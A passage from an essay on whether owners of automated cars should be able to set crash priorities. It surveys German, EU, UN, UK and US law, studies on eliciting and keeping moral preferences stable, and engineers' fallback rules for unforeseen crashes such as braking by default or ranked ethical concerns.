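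A car probably cannot reduce the number of victims without sometimes offsetting some victims against others. The Ethics Commission compares such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance but lowers everyone's risk. It says that programming a car to minimise victims could likewise be acceptable if this reduced every road user's risk equally. The commission refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, but adds that if several people are already in imminent danger, it seems reasonable to lose as few of them as possible. Its members admit that they did not fully agree.

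The reference to equal reductions in risk matters because people who always walk and people who always ride would not benefit equally from the same programming. If the commission meant this condition strictly, very few rules could satisfy it.

The commission also had to deal with a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a law that would have let the state shoot down a hijacked airliner. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a member of the commission explains that the plane contains real, identifiable people, whereas programmers aim to reduce casualties without knowing who the victims will be. This difference doesn't seem to be enough. Parliament didn't know who would be on the plane when it passed the law, and the car's victims are just as real when it hits them. It matters more whether the victims were already in danger.

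The Ethics Commission was wary of letting the state decide. In its example, a car on a hillside road detects children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to drive over the cliff and die, or risk killing the children. If a programmer makes that choice in advance, someone other than the person whose life is at stake has decided, even if the choice is right. The commission saw a danger of the state acting "in a very paternalistic manner". It also thought that nobody should impose a duty on users to sacrifice themselves. This leaves room for an owner to choose to risk her own life, but not to sacrifice uninvolved people.

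### Germany's 2021 act and Kirchmair's criticism

Parliament turned some of the commission's rules into law. As Kirchmair explains, section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act requires cars with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority over other interests. If it cannot avoid harm to human life, it must not weigh people differently based on their personal characteristics.

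The details came in a decree, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which parliament last amended in May 2026. As issued, it contained what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule", a response to Christoph von Hugo's statement that Mercedes cars would put their occupants first. Under this rule, if a car can save its occupants only by endangering the lives of people outside, it must not treat protecting those people as less important.

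Parliament neither adopted the commission's general ban on offsetting victims nor required cars to save the larger group. Kirchmair objects that manufacturers can therefore program a car heading for five people either to carry on or to turn towards one. He thinks companies and private individuals have no right to make such decisions, except in emergencies such as threats to their own lives. He also argues that software needs more precise instructions than people do, so lawmakers will have to "put numbers in the law".

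Kirchmair bases the state's duty to regulate on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. In his view, the article neither forbids nor requires programming that saves the larger group. He discusses the *Finogenov* case, which concerned the gas that Russian forces used in 2002 to end a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre. The European Court of Human Rights found that using the gas did not in itself violate the right to life, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving. A person in a car's path may also have a real chance of surviving. But Kirchmair concedes that the gas was also meant to save the hostages it endangered. Turning a car towards a bystander isn't meant to save that bystander.

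He is surely right that parliament's silence leaves the decision to manufacturers. It is harder to say whether parliament should have settled the question, since its own experts could not agree. Parliament could at least make manufacturers publish what their cars will do. The Ethics Commission recommended something similar in rule 12, which calls for transparent guidance on programming that an independent body would review.

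### Would an owner's setting be legal?

None of the main laws on automated driving expressly gives owners a right to choose crash priorities. German and EU rules forbid certain choices, while the others do not address the matter.

| Law | Passengers first | Outsiders equal or first | People ranked by age, sex and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (2021 act, 2022 decree) | Forbidden | Unaddressed | Forbidden |
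| EU type approval (2022 regulation) | Forbidden | Unaddressed | Forbidden |
| UN Regulation 157 | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Unaddressed |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Unaddressed |
| US federal and state rules (2023) | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Unaddressed |

Germany's Mercedes rule seems to cap the ethical knob at 0.5, which gives passengers and third parties equal weight. The act and the decree do not expressly stop an owner from choosing a lower, more altruistic setting. This result is close to what consent would justify for someone travelling alone, but the rules do not address an altruistic owner carrying passengers.

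German owners are unlikely to get such a knob soon. The draft decree that the Bundestag published assumed that private citizens would not keep autonomous vehicles for the foreseeable future, so the "owner" would usually be a company. Manufacturers also need official approval for these vehicles, and every extra setting would give the authorities more to test. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the industry association Bitkom already asks for simpler approvals and fewer duplicate checks.

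The European Union adopted similar rules in 2022 for approving fully automated vehicles. According to Kirchmair, Regulation 2022/1426 forbids weighting people by personal characteristics and forbids treating lives outside the car as less important than lives inside it. Manufacturers should also take account of how vulnerable different road users are. This might justify giving a pedestrian more weight than a passenger with a seat belt and airbags, but the regulation does not specify how much more. It also requires cars to minimise risks to occupants and other road users. Kirchmair notes that one could read this as either allowing or not allowing a car to turn towards a smaller group.

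United Nations Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 allows automated lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h on motorways. The system must be free of unreasonable risks to occupants and other road users, but the regulation does not set how much weight each group's safety should get. A setting that favours the occupants might fail this test only if the preference is extreme.

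In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a car only if it can drive itself safely and legally. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A car could meet that standard overall and still give its passengers most of the benefit, as in the example of the two makers. The Act does not mention crash priorities, but the principles could. The Act also generally protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself. Some people want personal settings so that responsibility stays with the user, but because of this protection, British criminal law may often place it elsewhere.

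Kirchmair found in 2023 that neither federal nor state rules in the United States addressed moral dilemmas. Arizona's 2021 law, for example, requires driverless cars to obey traffic laws and to reduce the risk of a crash if the driving system fails, usually by stopping somewhere safe. California's more recent changes have allowed police, since July 2026, to send a manufacturer a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law.

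An American manufacturer that offered a passenger-first setting could still face a lawsuit after a crash. A jury might have to decide whether the company or the owner had taken reasonable care. A setting that accepted a pedestrian's death to spare the passenger a broken wrist would be hard to defend, whoever had chosen it.

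## Can owners state complete priorities?

Letting owners choose a car's crash priorities makes sense only if they can say what they want. With the ethical knob, the owner just picks a number, but it sets only how much passengers count against everyone else. She may also care whether the car hits a child or an adult, or whether the person in front of it ran into the road. The more of these details she cares about, the harder it is for her to cover every case.

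### How many answers the car would need

Economists call a person's preferences complete if, for any two outcomes, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They usually also require the preferences to be transitive, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. An owner whose preferences met both conditions could in principle rank every crash outcome from best to worst, with ties, and an engineer could use that ranking to find which of any two outcomes she preferred.

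Suppose a carmaker asks an owner to rank eight priorities, such as saving the most people, protecting passengers and sparing children. Comparing each with every other takes 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 questions, which she could answer in a few minutes. If her preferences are transitive, some answers settle others, so 16 well-chosen questions are enough to identify her ranking among the 8! = 40,320 possible strict orders.

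An owner can rank her priorities without ranking the possible outcomes of a crash. If she puts sparing children above saving the most people, a car that applied her ranking literally would kill twenty adults to save one child. She probably doesn't mean that, and the carmaker has to ask her about particular groups of people to find out what she does mean.

Suppose the software can distinguish 20 kinds of being, such as adults, children, cyclists and dogs, and each group at risk has between one and five members. There are 20 possible groups of one, 210 of two, 1,540 of three, 8,855 of four and 42,504 of five, for a total of 53,129. Comparing every pair of groups would take about 1.4 billion questions (53,129 × 53,128 ÷ 2). An owner who answered one every second, day and night, would need nearly 45 years. Transitivity again lets the owner skip most pairs, but even the most efficient order of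 questions could require about 757,000 answers, or 263 eight-hour days at ten seconds each.

This count assumes that everyone in the group the car hits will die. If each group could face just ten levels of risk, there would be about 141 billion pairs, and the owner's choices among them would still not cover nonfatal injuries such as broken legs.

No regulator could rank all these outcomes by hand either. Legislators would instead adopt a formula, such as minimising expected deaths, and an owner could do the same. But she would then be accepting the formula's results in a billion cases she has never considered, and she might object to some of those results if she saw them.

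### Unasked, undecided and inconsistent

A car can lack a clear instruction because nobody asked the owner about the case, because she has no preference, or because her answers conflict. An engineer who treats these as the same problem will sometimes apply the wrong remedy.

If an owner's stated priorities are incomplete because nobody asked her about some of them, the remedy is to ask her or to predict what she would say from her other answers. Such a prediction can be right or wrong, because she has a view or would form one if she thought about it.

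Asking an owner again is less useful if she has no preference. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish two ways this can happen. Someone who must choose whether a trolley spares an old sandwich or a plastic bag has no real reason to prefer either. Someone who must choose between her mother and 1,000 strangers has strong reasons on both sides, and may be unable to reach a decision she would endorse. A survey that forces a choice would record a preference in both cases.

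Philosophers tell these apart by improving one option slightly. If the trolley would spare a banknote along with the plastic bag, the choice becomes easy. But if she can't choose between her mother and 1,000 strangers, adding one more stranger is unlikely to help. So she can't have thought the original options exactly equal, or the extra life would have decided it. Joseph Raz concluded that such options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Ruth Chang thinks they can still be comparable, and calls them "on a par". Others suspect one option is better and the person can't tell which, in which case more thought might help.

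When the owner is indifferent, a coin toss is a reasonable way to choose, at least as far as her own wishes go. It is harder to defend when she is torn, since she may think it monstrous to leave her mother's life to a coin. Also, if the software recorded saving her mother as tied with saving 1,000 strangers and with saving 1,001, transitivity would imply that saving 1,001 strangers is no better than saving 1,000, which she would surely deny. It would be more faithful to her views to record that she could not decide, and then ask whether she wants to adopt a policy for such cases or let somebody else choose one.

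Conflicting answers need a different remedy. Suppose an owner would save a boy rather than a man, a man rather than a woman, and a woman rather than a boy. No ranking fits all three answers, so the carmaker should show her the conflict and let her revise one. If she gave the answers a year apart, she may have changed her mind, and the latest answer should probably count.

A rational person can have gaps in their preferences. The economist Robert Aumann argued in 1962 that completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, partly because a sensible person may decline to rank some outcomes. But the car has to do something in every crash, even when its owner has not ranked the possible outcomes.

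### Do people give the same answer twice?

The best recent evidence on whether people repeat their moral answers comes from a study of hypothetical kidney transplants. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed, for example, in how many years of life they would gain and how long they had been waiting. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order.

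People almost always gave the same answer each time they saw a pair on which nearly everyone agreed. In the larger of the two studies, which analysed 52 people, they gave their usual answer to these pairs at least 99 per cent of the time, compared with 86 to 88 per cent for three controversial pairs. Choosing by coin toss would produce about 59 per cent over twenty presentations, so these answers were far from random, but only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

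Carelessness doesn't seem to explain much of this. The software asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back in less than 2 per cent of trials. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answers, averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 for one pair. Boerstler and colleagues found that choices were least stable when participants' other answers implied that the two patients had similar claims. Some participants may have been indifferent between the patients, in which case switching was not inconsistent.

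The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. The predictions matched about 80 per cent of the time for the same person on different days, and about 73 per cent of the time for two different people. This comparison probably understates the gap a little, because the researchers fitted the models of different people to all of their sessions, which should make those models less noisy. The method itself also accounts for some of the disagreement, since an imaginary person who followed a fixed rule perfectly scored only 89 per cent on the same-person test.

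In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions each. Participants changed their answers to the same question 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the question, and more often when it involved several trade-offs. Models fitted to different sessions also agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew. The study lasted only about two weeks, whereas someone might own a car for ten years.

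Some participants relied more and more on the factor they thought most important. They may have been working out what they believed, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Software should give their later answers more weight only in the first case. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which it was from choices alone, so they will have to ask people for their reasons.

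People's answers about crashes might be more or less stable than their answers about kidneys. According to Boerstler and colleagues, an earlier study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that 8 to 20 per cent of people changed their minds about dilemmas like the trolley problem, which is a similar range. If people mostly change their minds about close calls, an owner loses little by her own standards when the car acts on her earlier answer. But a pedestrian hit by the car loses a great deal, and might reasonably want a better basis for the decision than the owner's mood on the day she bought the car.

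### Passenger or pedestrian, fast or slow

People's answers also depend on whose position they imagine themselves in. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, showed 128 people in a Danish laboratory 28 crash scenarios in which a car had to kill either its passengers or pedestrians. Everyone judged each scenario as an observer, then again as a passenger and as a pedestrian. Some participants had less than five seconds for each decision, while others had up to a minute.

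| Imagined position | Chose to kill the pedestrians, under 5 seconds | Chose to kill the pedestrians, up to 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 32% | 43% |
| Observer | 39% | 50% |
| Passenger | 55% | 58% |

The same people were therefore much more willing to kill pedestrians when they imagined themselves in the car. People also protected pedestrians more when they had to hurry. In one of the online studies by Frank and colleagues, a car had to kill one pedestrian or two passengers. Among people who imagined being the pedestrian, 4 per cent of the fast group chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with 60 per cent of the slow group. The true effect is probably smaller, because the 286 people analysed were divided among six groups and the researchers had excluded people who answered at the wrong speed.

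In another of their studies, 18 per cent of people chose to kill the pedestrian when they imagined being a passenger in the front seat of a self-driving car, compared with 45 per cent when the passenger was in the back. The seat ought not to matter, because the passenger had no control over the car in either one, but people may have held a passenger in front partly responsible. A carmaker could shift its customers' priorities by changing where the passenger sits in the questionnaire's picture.

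Perspective doesn't always matter this much. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) had 184 people watch crashes in virtual reality from different positions. Almost everyone, including those in the passenger's seat, preferred that the car hit a parked van rather than two pedestrians. When the alternative was driving off a cliff, opinion split roughly evenly, and passengers were less willing than observers or pedestrians to choose the cliff. Average confidence also fell from 67 to 44 on a scale of 0 to 100. A carmaker that recorded only people's choices would miss how unsure they were about the cliff.

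In another virtual-reality study, *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) gave 189 people control of a car and four seconds to choose a lane before it hit someone. The participants were surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves to save others, and would swerve onto a pavement if that saved more lives. They faced each situation only once, so the experiment can't show whether they would have made the same choices the next day, and none of them was in danger.

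The method of asking people about their priorities seems to matter less than one might fear. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, compared virtual-reality driving with written descriptions, and short time limits with longer ones. Participants saved children about 90 per cent of the time and elderly people about 10 per cent of the time, with little change between methods. The one clear exception came in the second of their two studies, where people valued the elderly more in the realistic scenes than in the written ones. Strong preferences may well stay the same when the method changes, even if choices in close calls do not.

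An owner filling in a form in a showroom will naturally think of herself as a passenger, though she is also sometimes a pedestrian. The carmaker could ask her to judge each crash from both positions and point out any difference between her answers. It should also give her time to think. In the driving experiment in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017), one lane was sometimes empty. People with four seconds to react hit the only obstacle 3 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for people with one second. The collisions at one second were mostly mistakes that nobody would want a car to copy.

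### Inferring the rest from a few answers

No owner can answer a billion questions, so any detailed personal setting will have to rely on inference. The simplest method gives every kind of obstacle a number, its "value of life", and the car spares whichever has the higher number. Sütfeld and colleagues tested this with 17 obstacles and an empty lane, which makes 153 possible pairs. About a hundred people drove a virtual car, and each made nine choices at each speed. The researchers combined the choices and estimated the 18 values that best explained them.

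The values also give probabilities. A boy scored 2.76 and a man 2.12, a difference of 0.64, so the model predicted that people would save the boy 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.64) = 65 per cent of the time. When people had four seconds to decide, the model predicted 92 per cent of their choices. A more complicated model with a separate number for every pair predicted only 89 per cent, because it had too few answers to learn from.

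This is impressive, but many of the choices were easy. A cruder model that treated all single humans as equal, and all animals as equal, was right 91 per cent of the time. The values therefore did little to explain choices between one human and another, where owners are most likely to disagree. The scale also conflicted with some direct answers. People killed the man in four of the five trials that paired him with a woman, but his score was higher than hers, so the model predicted that they would usually save him. Five trials are too few to show whether the scale or the direct answers were right.

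People tended to save the goat over the boar, the boar over the deer, and the deer over the goat, so no single ranking could match all the choices among animals. Each person may still have been consistent, because combining clear individual rankings can produce a cycle. Basing the setting on one owner's answers would avoid this problem, but the carmaker would have far fewer answers to work with.

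Suppose one owner answers four questions about crashes in which one side is certain to die:

- One child or two adult pedestrians: she saves the child.
- One child or three adult pedestrians: she saves the adults.
- Herself or one adult pedestrian: she saves herself.
- Herself or two adult pedestrians: she saves the pedestrians.

Let an adult pedestrian count as 1, a child as *c* and the owner as *s*. If the value of a group is the sum of the values of its members, her answers imply that *c* is between 2 and 3 and *s* is between 1 and 2. The software can then settle many cases that she never considered. But other rules fit her four answers equally well and settle some of those cases differently.

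| Case she was never asked about | Saved if values add up | Saved under another rule that fits her answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two children or four adults | The children, because 2*c* is more than 4 | The adults, if having any children in a group adds a fixed bonus |
| Herself or one child | The child, because *c* is more than *s* | Herself, if she would give up her life only for two or more people |
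| A 50% risk to a child or certain death for an adult | The child, because 0.5*c* is more than 1 | The adult, if she always prefers a risk of death to a certain one |

Under the fixed bonus, each person counts as 1, and a group with at least one child gets an extra amount between 1 and 2. One child still counts as between 2 and 3, but two children together count as only between 3 and 4, so the car saves four adults instead. The owner's answers are the same under both rules, so whoever wrote the software decided which group the car would save.

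More questions would help if they were the right ones. Active learning uses the answers so far to choose the most informative next question. If the software assumes that values add up, it might ask her to choose between two children and five adults, which tests whether *c* is above or below 2.5. Similar questions can keep narrowing the range. But if she applies a fixed bonus, the software would be getting a more and more precise estimate of a number that doesn't describe her.

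Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested active learning on simulated people. It worked well when they had stable preferences and the software assumed the right kind of rule. It lost much of its advantage over random questions when they used if-then rules that the software could not represent, or considered facts that the software did not have. When people who weighed ten features suddenly switched to entirely new priorities, active learning did no better than random questions afterwards, and sometimes worse, because it had chosen its questions to suit their old priorities.

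Flanigan and Si found in simulations that letting people report indecision could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their priorities. If an owner can't choose between one child and three adults, her indecision shows roughly how many adults she weighs equally with one child, whereas a forced answer shows only which side she picked.

Some of an owner's priorities would not show up in her judgments of individual crashes, however many she judged. For example, she might not mind whom the car hits in a particular crash, as long as cyclists don't suffer more than their share of the harm overall. Flanigan and Si prove that researchers cannot detect the strongest preferences of this kind from comparisons within single cases, even if they know to look for them. This is probably a bigger problem for a regulator surveying the public than for an owner, whose car may never face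 even one such crash.

The carmaker could at least show the owner what it has inferred. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes an experiment in which 450 people judged moral dilemmas and researchers fitted models of their preferences. Participants then saw summaries of the considerations that each model weighted most heavily for and against an option. They also rated predictions about new cases on which two models disagreed. The median session took about 14 minutes, which is short enough to ask of a car buyer. With this method, a carmaker could show the owner the two children and the four adults and let her choose between adding up values and applying a fixed bonus. She would still be choosing between rules that the carmaker had thought of.

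## Default rules for what the owner did not foresee

Even if a carmaker questions an owner carefully, her car may meet something neither of them foresaw, such as a mattress falling off a lorry or a shape in the road that the software cannot identify. Someone has to write a fallback rule for such cases. Engineers have suggested several, which differ a good deal in how much they let the owner decide.

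### Choosing a whole theory

An owner might choose a moral theory, instead of answering questions about particular crashes, in the hope of covering every crash. *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Millan-Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse, 2020) describes a University of Sheffield system in which the user picks one of six theories on the car's screen: utilitarianism, distributive justice, altruism, ethical egoism or one of two versions of deontology. The car stores the choice and uses it only if it has no safe manoeuvre.

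Each theory ranks the same eight concerns. The table gives two of the rankings.

| Priority | Utilitarian | Deontological |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm as few people as possible | Do not harm people outside the car; do not harm children or incapacitated people inside it (tied) |
| 2 | Keep injuries to each person as small as possible | Harm as few people as possible |
| 3 | Do not harm passengers; do not harm people outside the car (tied) | Keep injuries to each person as small as possible |
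| 4 | Do not harm vehicles with people in them | Do not harm passengers |
| 5 | Do not harm children or incapacitated people inside the car | Do not harm vehicles with people in them |
| 6 | Do not harm animals | Do not harm animals |
| 7 | Do not hit objects | Do not hit objects |

The deontological ranking gives a child in the back seat the same protection as a pedestrian because children, unlike healthy adults, do not know and accept the risk of travelling by car.

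Ties can lead to outcomes that hardly anyone who chose utilitarianism would have had in mind. Suppose a utilitarian owner is travelling alone, and her car must either kill a pedestrian or swerve into a wall and kill her. One person dies either way, so the top two concerns do not settle the choice, and the theory ranks passengers and pedestrians equally. Millan-Blanquel and colleagues give no tie-break. If the car continues down the list, it eventually reaches the rule against hitting objects, so it kills the pedestrian to avoid hitting the wall. If the pedestrian had a dog that would also die, the car would kill the owner instead, because animals rank above objects.

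The ranking also seems to conflict with the way the car chooses a manoeuvre. According to Millan-Blanquel and colleagues, it takes the one that complies with "the greatest number of the constraints". If the owner in the same crash had chosen altruism, which ranks people outside the car first, her car should hit the wall. But hitting the wall breaks two constraints, on harming passengers and on hitting objects, while hitting the pedestrian breaks only one. A car that counted broken constraints would therefore kill the pedestrian under all six theories, since they contain the same concerns and a count ignores their order. Perhaps the designers want the car to count only when the ranking produces a tie, but they do not say so, which leaves it unclear whether the altruist or the pedestrian would die.

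The law would also limit the user's choice. The car could not sacrifice two or more people to save one, and egoism would apply only when there were as many people outside the car as inside. Millan-Blanquel and colleagues do not say which theory replaces egoism in other cases. An egoist with two pedestrians in front of her car would therefore depend on a rule she had not chosen.

None of the eight concerns covers something the car cannot identify. The designers do assume that every other moving vehicle has people in it, which is a sensible fallback, though it will be wrong about an empty robotaxi.

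### Taking the least unethical plan

The Sheffield engineers adapted the idea of ranked concerns from *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), in which the whole ethical part of the software is a fallback. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, also by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes an earlier version for an unmanned aircraft. The aircraft normally follows plans that comply with the Rules of the Air, the traffic laws for pilots. It uses ethical reasoning only if it has no plan for the situation or its plan is not working. It then gets new plans from separate planning software, each with a list of the concerns it might violate, and chooses the least unethical.

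In one example, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A crewed aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, the runway has lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the right side. The designers rank four concerns from least to most serious: damaging the unmanned aircraft (1), hitting airport hardware (2), hitting people (3) and hitting a crewed aircraft (4).

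| Plan | Concerns at risk |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Itself (1), hardware (2) |
| Turn right | Itself (1), people (3) |
| Go straight on | Crewed aircraft (4) |

To compare two plans, the software ignores the concerns that both violate and picks the plan whose most serious remaining violation is less serious. The aircraft therefore turns left, even though this violates more concerns than going straight on. A rule that counted violations would send it straight on, at the risk of hitting the crewed aircraft, because that plan violates only one concern.

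The same procedure can run more than once. In another example, an intruder flies straight at the unmanned aircraft, which turns right, as the Rules of the Air require. The intruder keeps coming. No lawful plan remains, so the unmanned aircraft turns left. When the intruder matches that turn too, the unmanned aircraft returns to base. A car about to crash would rarely have time for three attempts, so its fallback would have to work the first time.

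One advantage of this design is that engineers can check it mathematically. Dennis and colleagues used model checking, in which a program explores every state a system can reach. They proved that whenever the aircraft chose a plan that violated a concern, every untried plan violated a concern at least as serious. Each proof took less than half a minute.

But such a proof covers only the choice between plans, and the 2016 paper says that the machine chooses correctly "to the best of its beliefs". If the planning software fails to detect the person beside the runway, the aircraft may hit him even though the proof holds. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) notes that the machine relies on an outside source to tell it which principles each action would breach. The machine also takes the ranking as given, so the mathematics would be the same whether an owner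 or a regulator supplied it.

Dennis and colleagues assumed that the designers knew every phase of the flight and had written a ranking for each, so their work did not solve the problem of truly unfamiliar surroundings. If two situations overlapped, one ranking might compare damage to the aircraft with damage to a building, and the other might compare damage to the aircraft with harm to an animal. Neither would show whether the building or the animal mattered more. Rankings written by experts can therefore have the same kind of gap as an owner's priorities.

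### Braking and evading

*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) proposes a simpler fallback. In its first phase, every car would follow a few widely accepted rules, such as preferring injury to death and property damage to injury, and giving vulnerable road users the most protection. Developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists would agree on the rules openly. If two manoeuvres would cause similar injuries, the car would use a separate safety metric, perhaps starting from the value-of-life estimates that doctors use. If no rule applied, the rules conflicted or the ethical action was uncertain, the car would "brake and evade".

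The car may have no safe way to evade. In one of Goodall's examples, a bus veers into a car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on or try to squeeze past on the right. Squeezing past avoids a crash if the bus corrects its course, but the bus probably won't, and the resulting crash would be worse than a head-on one. An instruction to evade seems to favour squeezing past, which may well be the wrong choice. Millan-Blanquel and colleagues similarly object that braking and evading is not a feasible solution once a collision is unavoidable. That goes a little too far, since braking would usually make the collision less severe, but braking doesn't settle which way the car should steer.

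Goodall intended this fallback to be temporary. In his next phase, people would score possible responses to real and simulated crashes, and a neural network would learn from their scores what to do in cases the rules did not cover. The rules would still limit what the network could do. The fallback would then depend on who scored the responses and which crashes they saw.

### A child or an empty box

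Suppose a car cannot stop before it reaches an object that its software cannot identify. The software estimates a 0.3 probability that the object is a child and a 0.7 probability that it is an empty box. If the object is a child, going straight would certainly kill the child, even with the brakes on. Swerving carries a 0.1 risk of killing the passenger.

If the car gives the passenger and people outside equal weight, going straight scores 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and swerving scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The car chooses the lower score, so it swerves. If the owner, who is also the passenger, has set the ethical knob to give herself a weight of 0.8 and people outside 0.2, going straight scores 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and swerving scores 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the car goes straight. In a hundred such encounters, going straight would kill about 30 children and swerving about 10 passengers.

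The owner said how much her life should count against another person's, but nobody asked her about an object that might not be a person, so it is not obvious that her instructions cover that case. The designer has to decide whether to apply her weights to such an object or have the car use a different rule.

| Rule for an unidentified object | Going straight | Swerving | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
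| Use the owner's weights and the probabilities | 0.06 | 0.08 | Goes straight |
| Use equal weights and the probabilities | 0.15 | 0.05 | Swerves |
| Assume it is whatever is most likely, with the owner's weights | 0 | 0.08 | Goes straight |
| Assume it is a child, with the owner's weights | 0.20 | 0.08 | Swerves |

Arguably, the owner's weights should apply. If she has decided how much a death outside the car counts when it is certain, a 30 per cent chance of that death should presumably count 30 per cent as much. Her car would then swerve only if the chance that a child is there was above 40 per cent, compared with 10 per cent under equal weights.

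This argument assumes that she cares about risks in proportion to their probability, which she may not. It also assumes that she set the dial with children in mind. If she was thinking of adults and would count a child twice as much, going straight would score 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and her car should swerve. A designer who applied the 0.8 setting without asking about children could therefore misjudge her view, whether or not that view was fair to the child.

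Treating every uncertain object as a child is safer for children but can be very dangerous for passengers. If each of a hundred objects had only a 1 per cent chance of being a child, swerving around all of them would kill about ten passengers to save one child. The designer might instead require a minimum probability before the car treats an object as a person, but someone would have to choose that minimum.

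The method that Dennis and colleagues designed for aircraft would handle the box badly if engineers used it unchanged in a car, because it accounts for whether a plan risks violating a concern but not for how great the risk is. Either manoeuvre might kill someone, so the two tie on the most serious concern. Going straight might also damage property, while swerving might damage the car. Their general ranking treats damage to the machine itself as worse than damage to other property, so the car would go straight even if the object was almost certainly a child.

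### Is it better just to brake?

A car that brakes in its lane by default needs far less information than one that compares possible victims. The public seems to find this default acceptable. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) asked people about a car that could either brake in its lane and perhaps hit a pedestrian, or brake while swerving and perhaps hit a bystander on the pavement. The pedestrian's risk was 20, 50 or 80 per cent. The bystander's risk was 50 per cent in some cases, and in others the car could not estimate it.

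The Society for Risk Analysis' *To Crash or Swerve?* reports that more than 85 per cent of the 872 people in its first experiment wanted the car to stay in its lane, and about 70 per cent still did when the bystander's risk was unknown. Lower risk explains some of this preference. When the pedestrian's risk was 20 per cent and the bystander's was 50, staying was less dangerous, and nobody chose to swerve. But people also considered staying more acceptable when both risks were 50 per cent. Meder and colleagues conclude that people regard staying as a reasonable default even when it does not minimise the expected harm.

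In the second experiment, 766 people judged the car after learning what had happened. When it had stayed in its lane, the outcome made no difference to what they thought it should do. When it had swerved, about 40 per cent preferred swerving if it had hit no one, but less than 20 per cent did if it had hit someone. A regulator who needs a rule that people will still accept after a fatal crash has a reason to choose braking. But this doesn't show that braking saves more lives, and a regulator should be wary of choosing a more dangerous rule because it attracts less blame.

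The choice in these experiments was also between two people outside the car, so we can learn little from them about the case of the child and the box, where braking protects the passenger at the child's expense.

Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote as a doctoral student, argues that cars should brake by default in all crash scenarios, at least until they can manage the uncertainties of swerving. Braking avoids most of the complications of swerving. To justify a swerve, a car would have to estimate how much danger it was adding, even though other road users may behave unpredictably and the car may not have detected all of them. If it left the road, it might also lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle.

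This argument is strong when the car's estimates are poor, but weaker when there is good evidence that swerving is safer, as in the box example, where we stipulated the risks. Braking is also useless in some emergencies. Goodall describes an automated car stopped at a traffic light, boxed in by other vehicles, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Nothing the car can do will avoid a collision.

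Hölzer finds support in UN Regulation 157, which lets a car with automated lane keeping evade a collision only under three conditions:

- Evading must be at least as safe as braking for the car's occupants and other road users.
- It must not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path.
- It must not force a vehicle in the next lane to slow down unmanageably.

The safety condition does not settle whether the car may swerve to avoid the box. If evading must be at least as safe for each group separately, the car may not swerve, because swerving adds a 10 per cent risk to the passenger. If the total risk matters instead, the car may swerve, because 0.1 is less than 0.3. On the stricter reading, the fallback would protect the passenger more than a setting of 0.8 does, since at 0.8 the car would swerve for an object that was probably a child.

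Hölzer also argues that trolley-like dilemmas on the road would mostly result from someone breaking the law, and that it is questionable to endanger law-abiding people to save whoever caused the danger. But a car that cannot tell a child from a box cannot determine who is at fault, and a small child who runs into the road is hardly to blame in the way a reckless driver is.

He thinks Paulo and Kirchmair misread Bigman and Gray's second study. As he reads its supplementary data, the 82 per cent chose equal treatment, not saving more lives. If he is right, a car that brakes without counting people is closer to what the public wants than it seemed.

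### A required default that owners can change

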